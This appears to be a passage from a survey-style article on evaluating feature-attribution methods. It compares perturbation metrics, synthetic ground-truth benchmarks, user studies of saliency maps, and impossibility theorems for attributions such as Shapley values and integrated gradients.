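| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
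| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the Shapley procedure selects missed payments and inquiries. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would then have no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would help more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking the factors by individual effect would select credit history and credit use. Comprehensiveness is highest for missed payments paired with either credit history or credit use. Correcting such a pair lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the Shapley pair and only 4 for credit history and credit use together.

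Individual effects aren't a general solution either. If one penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Pixels 1 and 2 of the four-pixel example have the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, concluding that a lender who uses Shapley values must explain why dividing a joint effect fairly should matter more than pointing the applicant to the most useful correction.

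### What the evidence supports

Systematic error can explain part of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF on CIFAR-10. Chance variation between images can't, since both averages come from 10,000 images. Rong and colleagues' neighbour-based fill brought the MoRF and LeRF rankings much closer together, which a better fill shouldn't have done if the two removal orders tested unrelated claims. The good ranks that dummy methods received are also more likely to be errors than valid measurements of some other property, because a random map contains no information about the network.

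But better measurement can't remove all the disagreement. The four-pixel and four-feature models have exact scores and behave normally on every altered input, yet different maps still score best on different metrics. This happens because a feature's effect in both models depends on which others are present. In a linear model, each feature has the same effect whichever others are present, so a map of the exact contributions would come first, or tie for first, on AOPC, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, provided that all the tests used the same replacement values. Differences in the claim each metric tests therefore matter more when a model's features interact more strongly. None of these studies measured how much of the disagreement in a real network comes from such interactions and how much from faulty replacements.

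Shanklin and colleagues also reject a third possibility, that researchers disagree about the concept of faithfulness, because all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. However, they chose criteria of this kind, and their framework requires that the assessment use nothing else, which excludes retraining tests such as ROAR. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation would reject this standard. Their argument explains the conflict among tests that change the input of a fixed model, including the perturbation scores in the table at the start of this section, but it doesn't show that everyone means the same thing by "faithful".

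### What a comparison should report

The claim "Method A is more faithful" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that replacing method A's top 10 percent of pixels with the dataset mean lowers the probability of the predicted class more than replacing method B's does. Shanklin and colleagues also ask for the reason for choosing a test. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the book beside the dog has reason to use a removal test, while someone who wants the shortest sufficient evidence has reason to use insertion.

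A report should state the settings used, starting with the replacement value, and preferably give results for more than one such value. It should also state the size of the regions, the stopping point, the output recorded and how negative attributions are treated. The treatment of negative attributions matters because "least relevant" can mean the most negative pixels or those closest to zero. Gevaert and colleagues use logits and Tomsett and colleagues use probabilities, so their scores aren't directly comparable even where the metrics have the same name.

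A comparison needs two baselines that ignore the model, an edge detector and a random order. Tomsett and colleagues averaged the random baseline over 100 draws per image. A central bright spot is also useful because it shows how well a map can score just from photographers' tendency to center the subject. If any of these baselines beats the real methods, the metric isn't a sound basis for ranking them in that setting.

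Tomsett and colleagues note that earlier papers reported only mean scores, although the scores varied widely from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues suggest reporting the share of images on which one method beats the other, and a test that compares the two image by image. A method that wins on 55 percent of the images may have a clearly better average, but that average may poorly predict which method will score better on the next image, and the gain may not justify a much longer computation.

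Gevaert and colleagues propose a pilot study to choose which metrics to use, and demonstrate it on 64 ImageNet images. They discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3 and kept one from each group of closely correlated metrics. This saves computation, but a high alpha shows only that a metric is consistent, so a metric that always favoured edges would pass. The selection should therefore also depend on how each metric scores the baselines. In the demonstration, Grad-CAM beat Deep-SHAP on most of the remaining metrics, but lost clearly on a test that removes whole segments of the image and on one that counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

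Averaging such results into a single ranking gives an order that depends on which metrics and methods are included. Over the five metrics of the four-pixel table, the Shapley map has an average rank of 1.8, occlusion 2.0 and gradient times input 2.2. Adding a second copy of the occlusion map, as in the previous section, changes the similarity column. When the three original maps are ranked again with the new column, occlusion has the best average rank, 1.6, and the Shapley map's worsens to 2.0. Reporting each metric separately, next to the claim it tests, lets readers use the result that matches their own question.

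## Do good scores predict correct or useful explanations?

Researchers can test a metric by building a case where they already know which features matter, then checking whether the metric gives the correct map a better score than a wrong one. The four-pixel example is a small case of this kind.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, built larger cases from decision trees. A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one pixel, so anyone can see which pixels it used for a given image. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of simple shapes on black backgrounds and another on 50,000 images with textured backgrounds. For 2,000 further images of each kind, they mapped the pixels the tree had used, weighted by how well each test had separated the training labels. They considered these maps perfect, so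 they expected a sound metric to give them a perfect score.

| Metric | Expected value | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Correlation, one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

No metric gave the expected value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these metrics are too unreliable for real use, but that conclusion is too strong. A correct map need not have an AOPC of 1, since the best possible value in the four-pixel example is 0.56. The weights in the maps describe the training data, so they need not match a pixel's effect on the output for one image.

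The high infidelity probably comes from a mismatch of units. The trees predict averages of labels that lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so changing an image can't move the output by more than 1.84. An average squared error of 86 million must therefore come from the formula's other term, the attributions multiplied by the pixel changes. The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the same procedure produced both sets of maps. It is consistent with the suspicion that out-of-distribution inputs are the cause, since painting regions black changes a textured image more than a black one.

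### Does the metric prefer the right map?

A more reasonable requirement is that a metric give a faithful map a higher score than an unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues turned this into a number called diagnosticity, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends to explanations written in words, using edited language models. For a collection of pairs, each with one faithful explanation u and one unfaithful explanation v,

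Diagnosticity = share of pairs in which score(u) > score(v)

A metric that scores explanations at random gets about 0.5. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they ranked progressively noisier maps.

In the four-pixel example, the obvious unfaithful map is one that gives all its credit to pixel 4, which has no effect. Its AOPC is 0.32, its insertion score is 0.48 and its single-pixel correlation is −0.33. All three are worse than the scores of the Shapley, occlusion and gradient maps, so each of these metrics has a diagnosticity of 1 on the three pairs. Attribution entropy has a diagnosticity of 0, because the unfaithful map scores the same as the occlusion map and better than the other two.

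The result depends on which wrong maps the tester includes. For example, AOPC can't distinguish the Shapley map from the lopsided map described earlier, with the values 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 and 0. A tester can also design a wrong map to exploit a metric. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues showed that a deliberately absurd map, Fake-CAM, can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. This could happen with average drop because multiplying an image by a map that gives every pixel a value of 1 leaves the image unchanged, so the class score doesn't fall and the map gets a perfect result.

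### Models built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test attribution methods the way programmers test software, with many small cases that each isolate one behaviour. For most tests on tabular data, they set the network's weights by hand, rather than training it, so that it computes a chosen formula exactly. They then pair the network with synthetic data.

| Unit test | What the network does | What can go wrong |
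|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds up weighted features | Nothing should, so this is the baseline |
| Conflicting features | One feature cancels another's effect | Gradients are zero, so neither gets credit |
| Interacting features | One feature sets another's weight | A linear approximation fits badly |
| Pertinent negatives | A value of zero carries information | Multiplying by the input gives zero |
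| Uncertainty | Some features raise every class's logit equally | A method credits features that don't affect the probabilities |
| Shattered gradients | Slopes change abruptly | Tiny input changes alter the map |
| Boolean formulas | Combines true and false inputs with AND, OR and NOT | Credit depends on which inputs are necessary or sufficient |

In most of these tests, the score is the mean squared error between the map and the correct attributions. The uncertainty test instead measures the attribution assigned to the irrelevant features. By default, the benchmark uses infidelity only for general Boolean formulas, and max-sensitivity (the largest change in a map when the input changes slightly) only for shattered gradients. Lee and colleagues don't define correct attributions for these two cases, so their results rank attribution methods but don't show whether either metric gives better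 scores to correct maps.

One can check infidelity by hand on Lee and colleagues' example of conflicting features. A normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. If the temperature lowers the risk by 1 and the drug cancels this, the output is 0. Lee and colleagues define the correct map by removing the drug first and then the temperature, which gives −1 for the temperature and +1 for the drug. On their hand-built network, gradient-based methods give 0 to both. The table shows the infidelity of four maps when a tester removes each feature alone and then both together.

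| Map (temperature, drug) | Temperature removed | Drug removed | Both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient-based methods (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One-at-a-time occlusion (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Infidelity scores the correct map the same as the map that misses the conflict completely, and scores Shapley values better than both. The metric isn't necessarily flawed, because the "correct" map depends on the order of removal. If the tester removed the temperature first, both the temperature and the drug would get 0.

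The same choice affects the interaction test. Suppose a client's salary adds 1 to a credit score if the client is young and 3 if the client is old. For an old client, Lee and colleagues' formula assigns 3 to salary and 0 to age, while Shapley values assign 2 and 1, so an exact Shapley map counts as wrong. For the pertinent negatives test, Lee and colleagues say that a method should ideally give credit to a meaningful zero, but their published formula removes a feature by setting it to zero, so a feature that is already zero gets no credit. The correct map depends on the definition of importance, even when a researcher knows the whole model.

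The tests are more decisive where every reasonable definition gives the same answer. In the uncertainty test, the irrelevant features can't change the probabilities, so they deserve no credit. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the library Captum, had an error of 62.9 on this test, while most methods had zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to the probabilities instead of the logits. When they used the logits with the step included, the error fell to zero. A user comparing maps by AOPC might have blamed DeepLIFT itself for this software fault.

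### Four photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used trained image networks but controlled which parts of the picture could affect the output. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked each attribution method to explain the score for the class of one photograph. The localisation score is

L = positive attribution inside the photograph's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

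A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a map confined to the right cell scores 1. In an earlier version of the test, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid, so the other photographs can influence its output. In a grid with two breeds of dog, for example, fur in one photograph may count as evidence for the breed in the other, so a method that marks both dogs may be right.

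Rao and colleagues therefore cut the connections. In their DiFull version, the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate classification stage for each cell. No pixel outside a cell can affect that cell's score, so any attribution outside the cell is certainly wrong. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class. A less strict version, DiPart, allows some influence across the borders between cells.

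They tested two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class because it averages gradients over the whole grid, which loses the information about which of the two affected the score. RISE often assigned importance to disconnected cells because its random masks cover pixels in several cells at once.

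On the Grid Pointing Game, Grad-CAM was far better than integrated gradients and gradient times input, but only when each method was applied at its usual layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than explaining the whole network from the pixels onwards. Rao and colleagues found that the two gradient methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at that layer, and that Grad-CAM did badly when applied at the input. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer rather than the method. The difference in layers could also affect any other comparison between Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method, including the perturbation tests.

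Blurring also helped. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and then heavily blurred scored higher on the Grid Pointing Game than Grad-CAM at the final layer. This suggests that some of the gains Song and colleagues found from blurring were real. But the benefit depends on the network, since blurring improved the localisation of gradient times input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the signals between layers.

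Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't show whether a map is correct within the right cell. A method that picked random pixels in that cell would score 1 on DiFull. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) says that such benchmarks in general can identify incorrect methods but can't confirm correct ones.

### Does the network use what the researcher planted?

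Many benchmarks plant a feature in the data and then train an ordinary network. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, adds a short distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its position as the correct answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its correct maps mark the shapes, on the assumption that the trained network will use them.

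A correct attribution map can fall partly outside the object. Lee and colleagues drew shapes on textured backgrounds and trained one set of convolutional networks on data where every shape appeared equally often with every background. DeepLIFT put 94 percent of its attribution on the shape. For networks trained on a second dataset, where certain shapes appeared more often with certain backgrounds, the share fell to 52 percent. It fell because these networks had learned to use the background, not because DeepLIFT had become worse, so a map confined to the shape would have been wrong.

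Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compare perturbation scores with planted answers on synthetic time series. They expect the two to agree, because removing the distinguishing pattern should hurt the prediction. But a network might recognise the pattern from its first half alone. A map of only that half would then be more faithful to the network than a map of the whole pattern, even though it would match the planted answer less well. If the two scores disagree, the perturbation score may be the correct one.

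Researchers have three main replies to this objection:

- *Build the model as well as the data.* This guarantees that the model uses the planted feature, and it is why Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand.
- *Restrict what the network can see.* Rao and colleagues do this with DiFull, although it shows only which attributions are impossible.
- *Change the input and measure the response.* *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises many benchmarks for defining the truth independently of the model, and praises one that derives it from interventions on FunnyBirds, a synthetic image dataset. The answer then describes the trained network. But measuring interventions is itself a form of perturbation test, so perturbation metrics have an advantage when researchers judge them against it.

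One objection to the first reply is that hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones. Lee and colleagues concede that good performance on their networks doesn't guarantee it in practice, but they argue that the formulas represent real situations. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Method | Conflicting, hand-built | Conflicting, trained | Interacting, hand-built | Interacting, trained |
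|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | **0.060** | **0.000** | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | **0.000** | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | **0.000** | 0.124 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | **0.055** | 0.068 | 0.073 | **0.074** |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

In both tests, the best method on the trained networks differs from the best on the hand-built ones. The top few methods on the trained networks differ little compared with the variation between training runs, so their order is uncertain, but the large advantages seen on the hand-built networks have clearly gone. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads a conflict over many neurons, so that some gradient survives, whereas their hand-built one blocks it completely. So although a hand-built test is good for showing that a weakness exists, it gives a poor estimate of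 how often that weakness matters.

### Do the maps help people?

A correct map may still be useless. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public images with the label and confidence score from the network ResNet-34, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw ImageNet photographs, and the other saw photographs of dogs and had to tell breeds apart. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, altered slightly to make the network fail.

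Each participant answered 30 scored questions with one kind of help. Some saw only the confidence score. Others also saw one of three maps: a Grad-CAM map; a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the regions that best preserve the class score; or a salient-object map, which a separate network produces without any information about the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

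| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | **61.7** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | **61.7** |
| Three similar images | **76.1** | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a heatmap often marks a large part of the dog without identifying any feature that distinguishes the breed.

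These averages come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on the natural mix, without adversarial images. For ImageNet, the network alone, accepting its own label whenever its confidence was high enough, was right 80.8 percent of the time. People with the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and people with maps reached up to 88.8 percent. The salient-object map, which contains no information about the network's reasoning, was among those that raised accuracy by about 6 to 8 points over the network alone, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the main object. On the natural dog images, people did worse than the network alone whichever map they saw.

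Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predicted when a map would help. The scores were the pointing game and two measures of how well a map overlaps a human-drawn box around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on both datasets.

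This is good evidence against using box overlap as a substitute for a user study, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test AOPC or insertion, so we don't know whether either would do better. They also calculated the correlations across correctly classified images, so the results don't show whether the method with the best average score helps people most. The measure of help was also coarse, because the ImageNet group gave only about 4,800 answers across 450 images and five kinds of help, or roughly two per combination. Chance variation in so few answers would weaken even a real correlation.

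A follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers gave a similar result: the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent accuracy, and the six who saw similar images averaged 76.7 percent. Studies on other kinds of data are more favourable to attribution maps. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which maps helped people classify film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict low blood oxygen from medical records, though on house prices the maps helped little and sometimes did harm. They also cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to accept a prediction whether or not it was right. Cohen and colleagues' more recent study of 22 people recorded which maps participants preferred but didn't measure whether the maps improved their decisions.

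### What a map can't tell you about changing the input

People often use attribution maps to judge what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. They prove that such conclusions don't follow from the attributions of any method that is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output minus its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

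The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

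Suppose that a model's only feature is an applicant's income, x, with a baseline of 0, and that this applicant has x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B starts at 0 and rises twice as steeply, to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at the same rate, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete method gives income an attribution of 1 in both. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a small raise would increase the applicant's score, as in model A, or reduce it, as in model B.

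Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a user who looks at the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity the lowest over all the falling ones. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit. The same is true for deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all.

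A good perturbation score doesn't help the applicant predict what happens when income rises slightly. Setting income to zero lowers the output by exactly 1 in both models, as the attribution predicts, so the map has a perfect infidelity of 0 for both. But this score only measures how well the map predicts the effect of removing income. Averaging over thousands of applicants doesn't help, since every map could predict that effect perfectly and still not show whether a slight rise would raise or lower the output.

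Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that these failures are not limited to worst cases like B, which training may rarely produce. They prove that for a simple family of random curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the effect was large, when the feature varied by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result matters less because the features were single pixels, and few users need to know what a slight change to one pixel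 would do.

Some inferences are still valid under the theorem. Methods that are both complete and linear recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The plain gradient reliably shows whether a model's output responds to a sufficiently small change.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the output can change only at a limited rate, enough random trials will detect any effect above a chosen size. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features vary together. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, detecting a 1 percent change in the output with over 90 percent sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. For the loan applicant, one run at x = 1.1 may be enough, because model A gives 1.1 and model B gives 0.8.
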